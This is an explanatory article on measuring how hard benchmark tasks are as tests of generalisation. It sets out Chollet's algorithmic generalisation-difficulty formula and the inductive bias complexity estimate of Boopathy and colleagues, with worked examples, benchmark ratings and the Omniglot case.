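# Benchmark difficulty as a design target: measuring task complexity to build harder tests of generalisation

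## What makes a test of generalisation hard

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a procedure for producing them, and a scoring rule for comparing systems. One example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each system names what is in pictures it has not seen before, and its score is the share it gets right. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because every team faces the same test and anyone can repeat it cheaply.

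Most benchmarks are meant to measure generalisation, which is performing well on cases that differ from those a system learned from. To do this they have to be hard, because if the best systems all get near the maximum score (known as saturation), their scores can no longer be used to rank them. But there are many ways to make a task hard, and some are unrelated to generalisation.

### Training data and inductive bias

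A system can score perfectly on its training data by storing it. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that finds the stored input most similar to each new one and returns its answer. With unlimited data, which any video game can supply, such a table can reach any level of skill without getting better at handling anything new. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a division test whose only question is 1252/626, which a program can pass by always printing "2". Learning to divide becomes the better strategy only when the test uses a large set of randomly chosen divisions.

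Designers therefore test systems on cases they have held back. In an in-distribution test, these cases come from the same source as the training data, such as new photographs of cats and dogs for a system that learned from photographs of cats and dogs. In an out-of-distribution test, they come from a different source. Unseen cases can still come from the same source as the training data. CoinRun, a benchmark built on a video game, tests systems on unseen levels, but the same program generates the training and test levels, and Chollet counts success there as only a local form of generalisation. Chollet also asks whether the test is new to the developers, because a programmer who has seen the test tasks can write the solutions into the system, in which case the programmer has generalised rather than the system.

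Even on an in-distribution test, a learner needs more than data to generalise. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rules "true if above zero" and "copy the label of the nearest known point" both fit these points. The next point is −0.1 and its label is true, so only the second rule labels it correctly. The two training points favoured neither rule, so the learner's choice between them depends on its inductive bias. An inductive bias is any constraint, such as an architecture or a learning rule, that makes a learner prefer some of the solutions that fit its data.

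The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that no learning algorithm does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem, with all problems equally likely. A learner can beat chance only on problems that suit its inductive bias.

Suppose each input is three binary digits, so that there are eight inputs and 2⁸ = 256 rules for labelling them 0 or 1. The training data give the labels of six inputs. Four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the remaining two inputs. On each unseen input, two of these rules give 1 and two give 0. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, no method of choosing among the four predicts the unseen labels better than a coin toss. But if the true rule copies or inverts a single digit, a learner that considers only rules of that kind gets both unseen inputs right, because the six labels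 leave it with exactly one candidate.

The no free lunch theorem depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) contrasts this assumption with a preference for simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest description. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure well. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learners that work on a wide range of real tasks, but it does mean that calling a task hard to generalise on requires some assumption about the learner's biases.

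The usual measure of what a learner needs is sample complexity, the amount of data it requires to generalise. In the toy case, any five distinct examples are enough for the single-digit learner, because no two of its rules agree on more than four inputs. A learner with no restriction needs all eight. Sample complexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the task. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, instead hold the data fixed and measure how much has to be built into the learner. With six labels, the designer must single out one rule from four, which takes two bits of information. With three labels, the designer must single out one from 32, which takes five bits. They call this quantity inductive bias complexity, and they prefer it as a measure of difficulty because sample complexity leaves out the work of choosing a suitable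 kind of model.

### Complexity, distance and failure

People who call a task difficult may mean that the task itself is complex, that it differs greatly from what the test taker has learned, or that test takers often fail it. One word probably covers all three because they often occur together.

A task with many steps need not be a hard test of generalisation. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers by the school method takes 900 single-digit products, plus all the carrying and adding, but every step follows a rule that the test taker already knows. Now suppose the test taker is told to do addition before multiplication. Working out 2 + 3 × 4 then takes only two steps and gives 20 instead of 14, but someone who has met thousands of such sums under the usual rule may still write 14. Hernández-Orallo draws a related distinction between finding a method, such as learning to add from examples, and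 applying it, such as working out 234 + 998 once you can add. The long multiplication is hard only to apply. It is useful to keep "complexity" for properties of the task itself, such as the number of steps, and "difficulty" for how hard the task is for a learner with a given background.

Language models do make mistakes when rules are changed in this way. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a test built from premises that contradict what models have learned, such as an order of operations that puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on a comparison set and 41.2% on the altered problems, while a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the order-of-operations case, the model applied the old rule instead of the new one. Both models are very small by the standards of late 2026, so these results don't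 show how well the best systems would do.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying familiarity alone. Eight reasoning models added and multiplied numbers of up to ten digits in ordinary base 10 and in base 7, where a column carries at seven. The base 7 prompts spelled out the carry rule. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. The models solved every base 10 addition at least once, but on average a model failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base 7 multiplications. This was the highest share among the four combinations of base and operation, so it exceeds the share for base 10 multiplication, which uses the same digit-by-digit procedure in a familiar base. Some of the gap may come from length after all, because answers were capped at 10,240 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a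 time) and base 7 multiplication used 7,391 on average.

Complexity can also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five language models twelve classical computer science problems on lists of 10 to 100 items. They ranked the problems by worst-case time complexity, which is how fast a good algorithm's running time grows with input size, and compared that ranking with the number of tokens the models used. The rank correlations were close to zero, ranging from 0.008 to 0.213. One model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting, which computers do quickly, than on subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, which has no known fast general method. This is probably because a sorted list is a long answer and a single error makes it wrong, while a subset can often be found by trying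 a few plausible candidates. The comparison is imperfect because worst-case complexity describes the hardest inputs, and generated lists need not be among them.

The failure rate, the last of the three measures, is the easiest to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because it depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base 7 additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Difficulty also differs between people and models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to predict a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 language models. They recovered human difficulty ratings far more reliably than ratings derived from how models had performed.

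A high failure rate may also reflect a broken task. Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that a task can look hard because its environment makes success impossible, or easy because the system has already been exposed to it. Item response theory, a statistical model that estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability together, corrects for how strong or weak the test takers are, but these flaws still affect its estimates.

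### Why designers want a number

Many designers rely on judgement to assess difficulty, but one practical reason to measure it is to rank tasks. Designers need a ranking for tests that adapt to the test taker and for training courses that run from easy to hard. Finding the order by trial takes a lot of computation when the test takers are AI agents that work on a task for hours. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten runs on each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million input tokens, compared with about 4 million for predicting difficulty from the task descriptions.

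Calculating difficulty from a formula also helps designers make a benchmark harder once systems catch up with it. If they know which property made the tasks hard, they can give the next version more of that property. Otherwise, they have to write new tasks without knowing whether those will be harder.

The third use is to state, before anyone runs the test, what a success would show. Chess is the standard example of a test where this was not done. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves search, planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many expected that a machine would need these general abilities to beat a champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and according to Chollet, what its builders had learned carried over only to similar board games. Humans use those abilities to play chess, but nobody had established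 that winning required them.

### What a useful measure has to do

A measure of difficulty for tests of generalisation should, first of all, predict failure. Systems should fail more often on tasks with higher values, and this should hold for systems and tasks that were not used to construct the measure.

A predictor of task difficulty can score well on a common check without any information about the tasks. The check measures the probability that a successful attempt receives a higher predicted score than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. Krsteski and Meyer tried assigning the same difficulty to every task and still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. They therefore prefer to measure how well a predictor ranks tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. Their own predictor, which works from task descriptions, had limited success. Its rank correlation with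 the difficulties inferred from results was 0.399 when it had already seen tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on new benchmarks.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales of demand, including scales for kinds of reasoning and knowledge. It uses these ratings to predict the results of 15 language models on individual new items. This method outperformed predictors that work directly from the text, by the widest margin on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

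The difficulty should also come from generalisation, not from an irrelevant burden. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one item contains ten simple additions and earns credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes the item about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), although the reasoning required has not changed.

Contributors to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, have encountered many more burdens of this kind. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) criticises task authors who take a prompt that works and delete words until the models fail. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) adds scarce computing resources, wordy instructions and trick formatting to the list, and treats trial runs on models as a way to diagnose difficulty, not to define it. Whether a burden is irrelevant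 depends on the purpose of the test. *Good Benchmarks* objects to tasks that merely string other tasks together, but allows that coordinating several tasks is sometimes what a designer wants to test. The designer therefore has to name the ability being tested before anyone can apply this requirement.

A measure of difficulty can easily predict failure without reflecting how much of a task is new. The number of digits in an arithmetic problem, for example, predicts failure fairly well. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked small language models for products without letting them write out the working, and one model fell from 66.6% correct on numbers of one or two digits to 26.5% on pairs of three-digit numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports the same pattern for addition of numbers of up to 100 digits in much larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1; at 20 digits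 most of them already made a noticeable share of errors. But adding 100-digit numbers takes the same rule as adding five-digit ones, so extra digits add work and very little that is new. In that test, only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run code avoided this drop in accuracy.

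## Inductive bias complexity: definition and estimate

Measuring how much of a task is new, rather than how much work it takes, means comparing what the training examples supply with what the test requires. In 2019, Chollet proposed a formula for this based on the lengths of computer programs. In 2023, Boopathy and colleagues replaced program length with probability, which let them calculate values for real datasets.

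### Chollet's formula

The formula uses algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a bit string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. The conditional version, H(s | t), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given another string t as input. If t contains most of s, H(s | t) is small.

Programs are strings of bits too, so the same quantities apply to programs that solve a task. Chollet compares two of them. Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the test. TrainSol is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training situations. The generalisation difficulty of the task is then

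GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

The numerator measures how much editing it takes to turn the training program, TrainSol, into a program that passes the test. Dividing this by the length of the resulting program gives the task's generalisation difficulty, which is 0 if TrainSol already passes the test and 1 if TrainSol is no help at all.

In the earlier example of labelled points on a line, "true if above zero" is one of the shortest programs that fit the training points, but it fails on the next point. The nearest-point rule succeeds, but it is a longer program and has little in common with the threshold rule, so the difficulty is high. Chollet argues that the shortest program for past situations leaves out everything those situations did not require, and a later situation may require some of it. The simplest rule that fits may therefore fail to generalise, although people usually expect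 it to.

A variant of the formula also conditions on the system's initial state, giving H(Sol | TrainSol, initial system) / H(Sol). This ratio is near zero if the programmers have already written the solution into the system, however different the test looks from the training data.

Nobody can compute either version. Finding the shortest program that outputs a string would require running every program up to a certain length and keeping the shortest that prints it, but some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify which ones. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) explains that running the candidates for longer turns up shorter programs, so an estimate of H(s) falls towards the true value. But one can't in general tell whether the estimate has reached that value, and for any running time and any margin, it is still too high by more than that margin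 for infinitely many strings. Chollet's formula has a quantity of this kind in both its numerator and its denominator. Overestimating the numerator makes the ratio too large and overestimating the denominator makes it too small, so the estimated ratio can be too high or too low.

The ratio also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes H(s) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. Theorists usually treat this constant as negligible, but Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that it can change a ratio greatly. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich accepts that one could settle on a single language with as little built-in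 information as possible, and sees some value in the formula as a compact statement of the idea.

One way around the problem is to use a stand-in for program length. In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, Alspector (2021) discusses replacing H(s) with the size of a compressed file, and proposes counting how much of an agent's internal representation has to change when it meets something new. For example, if the agent stores facts as a network of linked concepts, the count would cover the concepts and links it has to add. The paper's examples are notional, so they don't show whether the count predicts difficulty. A known weakness of compression is that a compressor finds only some kinds of regularity. The digits of pi hardly compress, although a short program prints them. Vitányi considers compression reasonable for natural data, on the assumption that such data rarely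 contain this kind of hidden structure.

### From program length to probability

Boopathy and colleagues keep Chollet's central idea, which is to measure the information a solution requires beyond what the training data provide. They start from a hypothesis space, a very large set of functions from inputs to outputs. It should be broad enough to contain every kind of model that someone might reasonably try on the task, as well as the correct function. They treat all functions in it as equally likely, and then discard those that don't fit the training data. The inductive bias complexity is

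Ĩ = −log P(test error ≤ ε | training error = 0)

Here ε is the highest test error that still counts as generalising, and the vertical bar means "given that". With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If half of the functions that fit the training data also generalise, the task needs 1 bit of inductive bias, and if one in 1,024 does, it needs 10 bits. Picking fitting functions at random would take an average of 2 to the power Ĩ picks to find one that generalises.

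For a small enough task, such as the earlier one with 256 rules for three-digit binary inputs, one can calculate the complexity by counting rules. If the training set gives the labels of five of the eight inputs, 2³ = 8 rules fit, and only one of them labels all three remaining inputs correctly. If the target is zero test error, a fitting rule chosen at random generalises with probability 1/8, so the complexity is 3 bits.

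Adding a fourth digit while keeping five examples leaves 11 of the 16 possible inputs unlabelled, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules fit the examples and the complexity is 11 bits. This holds even if the fourth digit has no effect on the correct label, because the five examples don't establish that the digit is irrelevant, and the designer has to supply that knowledge.

The complexity for m digits and n examples is 2ᵐ − n bits. Each additional example reduces it by one bit, and each additional digit doubles the 2ᵐ term. With ten digits and five examples, the complexity is 1,019 bits.

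A looser target lowers these figures. Suppose a rule may mislabel up to one input in eight. With three digits and five examples, four of the eight fitting rules now qualify, and the complexity drops from 3 bits to 1. With four digits, a rule may make up to two mistakes, so 67 of the 2,048 fitting rules qualify and the complexity is 4.9 bits.

### The upper bound

Nobody can list the functions that might classify photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues derive an upper bound on the complexity instead. Each function in their space has coefficients θ, and the correct function has coefficients θ*. They look for a distance from θ* within which every function that fits the training data is certain to generalise.

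Consider a function that fits the training data perfectly, so that its loss at every training point is zero. Its loss at a test point depends on how far that point is from a training point and on how far θ is from θ*. Two constants limit how quickly the loss can grow. The first, L, is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the most the loss can rise when the function's output changes by one unit. The other, F, limits how strongly a change in the coefficients can alter the way the output varies from one input to another. The loss at the test point is then at most

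L × F × (distance between the two points) × (distance between θ and θ*)

Going from one test point to the whole test requires pairing up the training and test distributions. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and four training points sit at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Each training point is then paired with the quarter of the line around it, at an average distance of 1/16, so W is 1/16.

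The average test error is therefore at most L × F × W times the distance between θ and θ*. Every fitting function within a distance of ε/(L × F × W) has a test error of ε or less, which gives the bound:

Ĩ ≤ −log P(distance from θ to θ* ≤ ε/(L × F × W) | θ fits the training data)

The estimate is an upper bound because it doesn't count functions further from θ*, which may also generalise. The safe region shrinks when the target error is stricter, the loss or the family of functions is more sensitive, or the training and test data are further apart.

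The proof requires a loss, such as squared error, that depends only on the difference between the output and the correct output. The share of wrong answers does not meet this condition. The constant F exists if the functions are smooth (twice differentiable) and their inputs and coefficients are bounded. It may not exist for neural networks with ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner, although Boopathy and colleagues cite evidence that such networks behave much like smooth ones. The proof needs no assumption about how the training and test distributions are related, so the bound also covers out-of-distribution tests.

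Upper bounds can't strictly rank tasks. If the bound for one task is 1,000 bits and the bound for another is 500, the first task may still need less inductive bias than the second. A ranking by these bounds is therefore reliable only if each bound exceeds the true value by a similar factor.

### Making the bound computable

Estimating the bound requires a specific set of functions and a way to measure how many of them fit. Boopathy and colleagues estimate it using several approximations, which they present for classification.

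They assume that the inputs of each class lie on a separate sphere of radius r and dimension m. A sphere of dimension 1 is a circle, and one of dimension 2 is the surface of a ball. Here m represents the intrinsic dimensionality of the data, which is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. A photograph may have 150,000 pixel values, but they don't vary independently, so m is much smaller. They estimate m from the distances between neighbouring training examples. Halving the distance between neighbours takes twice as many points on a line, but 2ᵐ times as many in m dimensions.

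The next step is to limit the hypothesis space to band-limited functions, which are functions without very fast wiggles. One can write such a function as a weighted sum of waves, and the weights are its coefficients θ. The shortest wave allowed has a length of about δ, the smallest change in the input that should be able to change the output. For image classification, they set δ to the smallest distance between two training images of different classes. This gives a maximum frequency M = 2πr/δ, and K is the largest whole number for which √(K(K + m − 1)) is no greater than M. The number of distinct waves up to this limit is

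E = C(m + K − 1, m) + C(m + K, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. On a circle, E is 2K + 1: one constant, K sines and K cosines.

With d classes, a function has d outputs on each of d spheres, and every wave has two coefficients, so there are 2d²E coefficients. Each training example fixes d outputs, which removes d degrees of freedom. The functions that fit n examples therefore form a region of dimension 2d²E − nd. The region's true shape is unknown, so the estimate uses a disk of radius bd, where b is the largest possible output size.

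The functions that certainly generalise form a smaller disk inside it, with radius ε/(L × F × W). Halving a radius leaves a quarter of a flat disk's area, an eighth of a ball's volume and 1/2ᴰ of the volume in D dimensions, so each halving adds D bits. The bound is therefore the number of free dimensions multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the two radii.

That leaves W. They imagine dividing the spheres into n equal cubes, one around each training point, and take the typical distance between two points in a cube. This makes W proportional to r divided by the m-th root of n. They checked the approximation on simulated spheres of 3 to 19 dimensions with 10 to 500 points. The distance fell with n as expected, but in high dimensions it was larger than the fitted trend. After substituting everything, they arrive at the paper's Equation 9:

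Ĩ ≈ (2d²E − nd) × (log b + (3/2) log d + log K − (1/m) log n − log(ε/L) + log c)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for image classification |
|---|---|---|
| d | Number of classes | Known |
| n | Number of training examples | Known |
| m | Intrinsic dimensionality of the inputs | Estimated from distances between neighbouring examples |
| K | Highest wave number allowed | Calculated from m, δ and r, with r set to the norm of the largest training image |
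| E | Number of waves up to K | Calculated from m and K |
| b | Largest size of the output | 1, because the outputs are probabilities |
| ε | Target test error | Chosen together with L |
| L | Lipschitz constant of the loss | ε/L is 1% in most cases |
| c | Geometric factor from the spheres and cubes | √(m/6) × (2π^((m+1)/2) d / Γ((m+1)/2))^(1/m), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions |

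The first bracket is the number of coefficients that the training data do not determine, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify each one. Because the approximations can err in either direction, Equation 9 only estimates the upper bound and may fall below the true complexity. Boopathy and colleagues say they aimed to capture general trends rather than precise values.

Equation 9 also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the test. An out-of-distribution test would need a different value for W.

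### Dimension, resolution and data

The factor E dominates the result. With K = 20, E is 210 + 231 = 441 in two dimensions and 8,855 + 10,626 = 19,481 in four, which is 44 times as large. Doubling K to 40 in two dimensions halves the shortest wavelength, so the functions can carry twice as much detail in each direction, but E rises only to 1,681.

The table below works through Equation 9 for a small made-up task with two classes, outputs no larger than 1 and a target ε/L of 0.01.

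| m | K | n | E | Free coefficients | Bits for each | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 441 | 3,328 | 10.7 | 35,500 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 1,681 | 13,248 | 11.7 | 155,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 19,481 | 155,648 | 11.9 | 1,860,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 441 | 1,528 | 9.0 | 13,800 |
| 4 | 20 | 1,000 | 19,481 | 153,848 | 11.1 | 1,710,000 |

Doubling the detail multiplies the estimate by about four, and doubling the dimension multiplies it by about 52. Ten times as much data reduces the estimate by 61% in two dimensions but only 8% in four. The quantities in the second bracket have a much weaker effect because they enter through a logarithm. If the training data were ten times as far from the test data, the first estimate in the table would rise from 35,500 to about 46,600 bits. By this measure, even a large shift between training and test data adds far less difficulty than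 two more dimensions of variation.

Boopathy and colleagues describe difficulty as growing exponentially with dimension and only polynomially with detail. The power in the polynomial is m, so detail matters a great deal when there are many dimensions. At ten dimensions, doubling K from 20 to 40 multiplies E by 369. Exponential growth with dimension is a good description only while K is large compared with m, because the growth slows if K stays fixed. At K = 20, going from two dimensions to three multiplies E by 7.5, and going from three to four multiplies it by 5.9.

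Data contribute so little in high dimensions because a training example constrains these functions only near itself. Apart from the limit on short waves, nothing connects a function's outputs at distant points. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that without strong inductive biases, covering the range of ImageNet pictures closely enough would take about 10¹⁵³ training images. Real systems manage with about a million, so they must have built-in assumptions that link distant inputs.

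### What the numbers assume

The result depends most on the assumption that all functions in the space are equally likely. Because of this assumption, the estimate hardly depends on what the correct function is. Boopathy and colleagues consider a version of ImageNet in which the correct output is zero for every picture. If the function space stays the same, this trivial task gets the same value as the real one, and so does a version labelled by a function picked at random from the space. By Chollet's definition, the all-zero task has no generalisation difficulty, because the shortest program that fits the training data already passes the test.

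The all-zero task also shows how strongly the estimate depends on the frequency cutoff. Choosing a new cutoff for this task makes every change in the input irrelevant, since none changes the output. The space then shrinks to a single function, and the estimate falls from an enormous number to zero. The effect is less extreme for ordinary tasks, but a larger δ still shrinks the space and lowers the estimate sharply. Since δ is the smallest distance between examples of different classes, a few unusually similar images, or a mislabelled one, could change the estimate greatly.

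For the three-digit rules, a less even starting point lowers the complexity of some tasks and raises that of others. Suppose the six rules that copy or invert a single digit share half of the initial probability equally, and the remaining 250 rules share the other half equally. If the correct rule copies the first digit, five examples rule out the other five simple rules. The correct rule then holds 86% of the remaining probability, and the complexity is 0.2 bits instead of 3. If a simple rule fits the five examples but the correct rule is one of the more complicated ones, the complexity rises to 5.6 bits.

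Boopathy and colleagues note that one can generally make any initial distribution uniform by choosing different coordinates for the functions. The new coordinates also change the distances between functions, and the bound depends on those distances. Assuming a uniform distribution therefore replaces the choice of an initial distribution with a choice of coordinates.

A uniform distribution is probably unrealistic. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that in any realistic evolutionary setting, functions that simple circuits can compute turn up more often than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

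Their own experiment comes close to measuring the probability in the definition of inductive bias complexity, but for a space of networks instead of the space of all band-limited functions. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, the smallest of which had about 76,000 weights. They estimated how test accuracy is distributed among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Sampling settings at random would take far too long, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, they trained on as few as 30 images. For the smallest network, the typical weight setting that fitted those 30 images classified 28.5% of the test images correctly. With 600 training images, the figure was 75.0%. A function picked uniformly at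 random from a vast space would score close to 10%, which is chance.

Training adds bias too. Networks of the same design trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, scored 58.7% with 30 images and 88.5% with 600. In this experiment, both the architecture and the training method supplied information that the designer would have to provide under the uniform assumption. The networks were small and had unusual weights, and Pakman and colleagues don't present them as models of large-scale training.

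Requiring a perfect fit to the training data is less damaging, but it still excludes some good solutions. If a few training labels are wrong, a function that fits them all has learned the mistakes, and the best function for the test may not fit those labels. Boopathy and colleagues sketch an extension that allows a small training error, which they subtract from the target error when they calculate the safe distance. They leave the details to later work.

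The target error matters little by comparison. The estimates use targets of 0.1% for MNIST and 10% for ImageNet, to match what good systems achieve. Raising the MNIST target to 1% lowered the estimate by only 17%.

A follow-up, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024), replaces the uniform distribution with one that the user chooses. The method samples functions from this distribution, such as neural networks trained from different random starting weights, and records the test error of each. It then fits a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution to these errors and uses it to estimate the probability of reaching the target. For MNIST, the 2023 bound was about 10¹⁶ bits, whereas the new estimate was 2,568 bits for a broad family of smooth functions and 37.6 bits for neural networks. Both estimates are lower than the bound because the new method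 estimates the probability directly and uses a space that may be narrower. The difference between 2,568 and 37.6 comes only from the choice of space, since the method is the same.

The new estimates have a weakness too, because they rely on extrapolation. A value of 37.6 bits means about one network in 200 billion would reach the target. Nobody can train that many, so the figure depends on the fitted curve staying accurate far beyond the errors in the sample. The paper's error bound includes a term for any mismatch between the curve and the actual test errors. That term is zero only if the errors follow a curve of the assumed type.

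Even an exact value would not show where the bias comes from. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that measures expressing inductive bias as a single number give no way to test competing explanations of how a model's bias arises. Two models with the same test error get the same number of bits, even if one succeeds because of its architecture and the other because of its training method.

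## How inductive bias complexity guides the design of harder tasks

Equation 9 requires only a dataset, a target error and a few constants, so a designer can estimate a task's inductive bias complexity before training a model on it. Boopathy and colleagues did this for four image datasets, several control problems and a test of learning from single examples. They then varied some of these tasks one property at a time, and based their advice to benchmark designers on which changes raised the estimate most.

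### Ratings of existing benchmarks

For image classification, the estimates rise in the order most researchers would expect.

| Dataset | Content | Intrinsic dimensionality | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 14 | 10¹⁶ |
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | 19 | 10³¹ |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes | 27 | 3 × 10³² |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 48 | 10⁴¹ |

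Most of their calculations put ImageNet near 10⁴¹ bits, but one appendix gives about 2.5 × 10⁴³. The higher figure would not change any ranking below.

Dimensionality explains most, but not all, of this order. MNIST and SVHN are five dimensions apart and their estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, whereas CIFAR-10 has eight more dimensions than SVHN but an estimate only 30 times higher. This is partly because the closest images of different classes are 1.6 units apart in SVHN and 2.8 in CIFAR-10, so the functions allowed for SVHN can vary on a finer scale. In 27 dimensions, a difference of that size changes the estimate by a factor of a million or more.

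Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, received the highest rating. In its one-shot classification task, a system sees one drawing of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and must identify which of them a new drawing shows. Boopathy and colleagues estimate the task's inductive bias complexity at about 10¹⁴⁵ bits. They describe the learner as a function that takes in all 20 examples and returns a classifier, so its input has the combined dimensions of 20 drawings, whereas an ImageNet classifier takes in one photograph.

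The control tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and include Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target, and Half-Cheetah, in which a two-legged robot has to run. The dimensionality of each task is the number of variables the agent observes. Boopathy and colleagues used the same resolution, target error and amount of data for every MuJoCo task, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the number of variables. The estimates fall in the same range as those for images.

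These ratings don't account for exploration. A control agent collects its own training data and may never reach the useful states unless it tries unusual actions. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge this omission and regard exploration as a separate problem from generalisation.

### The advice to designers

In Cartpole, an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing its base left or right. In a noisy version, the agent gets unreliable readings of the pole's angle and speed and may need several to choose the right push. Each extra reading adds two dimensions to the input. The formula gives about 4 × 10⁹ bits if one reading is enough and 3 × 10¹⁷ if the agent needs two.

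Changes to ImageNet had similar effects. Adding dimensions of random variation to the pictures greatly raised the estimate. Going from 10 classes to 1,000, with the number of training images fixed, raised it by about five orders of magnitude. The amount of data hardly mattered. In a chart Boopathy presented at MIT in February 2023, the estimate fell only from about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ to 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bits as the number of training images grew by many orders of magnitude.

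Their main advice is to add dimensions of variation before adding detail. For a test on pictures of objects, this would mean varying the lighting and viewpoint before making the classes harder to tell apart. They also recommend testing whether systems can learn from a few examples, and hiding part of the state in control tasks so that the agent has to work from a history of observations. Their simplest suggestion is to add Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve) to the inputs of an existing task.

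Few-shot tasks get high complexity estimates because each input is a whole set of examples. The advice about few examples doesn't depend on data being scarce, since removing data barely changes the estimate.

### Omniglot as a test of the measure

A higher rating does not mean that a benchmark will last longer. Omniglot is rated far higher than ImageNet, but a program matched people on its one-shot task in the paper that introduced it. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, who created the dataset in 2015, report in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) that their program had an error rate of 3.3%, against 4.5% for people who answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The lowest error rate for a neural network fell from 8.0% in 2015 to 1.5% by 2017, in both cases with extra training data made by altering the drawings.

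In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), Polis and Ilin reduced errors to 2.5% without such extra data. Their network made no errors when it could use the fact that each of the 20 test drawings showed a different character. The best ImageNet model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) still got about 11% of the pictures wrong. The Omniglot figure would have been a bad forecast, but it was never actually one, because Boopathy and colleagues published their ratings in 2023, after these results.

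One can defend the rating by separating how much bias a task needs from how hard that bias is to find. The successful systems relied on strong built-in assumptions. The 2015 program had knowledge of how people draw characters. Polis and Ilin's network compares two drawings at a time and predicts whether they show the same character, so it never handles the combined dimensions of 20 examples. By the formula, this one idea supplies an enormous number of bits, yet it is the first thing many people would try. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how long researchers will need to solve a task.

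An audience member at the MIT talk made this point more generally. He argued that any function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. On this view, the relevant dimensionality is that of the largest piece, which would cut the estimates by many orders of magnitude, and the difficulty lies in finding the right pieces. Boopathy said this made sense. If the argument is right, designers should consider how a task's steps fit together as well as how many ways its inputs vary. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) offers some support. For formulas built by nesting one function inside another, the gap between test and training error grew with the depth of nesting and shrank with more data.

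Boopathy again replied to most objections that the numbers are meant to show trends. He also said that the measure is most useful for comparing tasks, since researchers can already compare models by their scores. His reply answers complaints about exact figures, but it is less convincing for Omniglot, where the comparison between two tasks is off by much more than imprecision about either task would explain.

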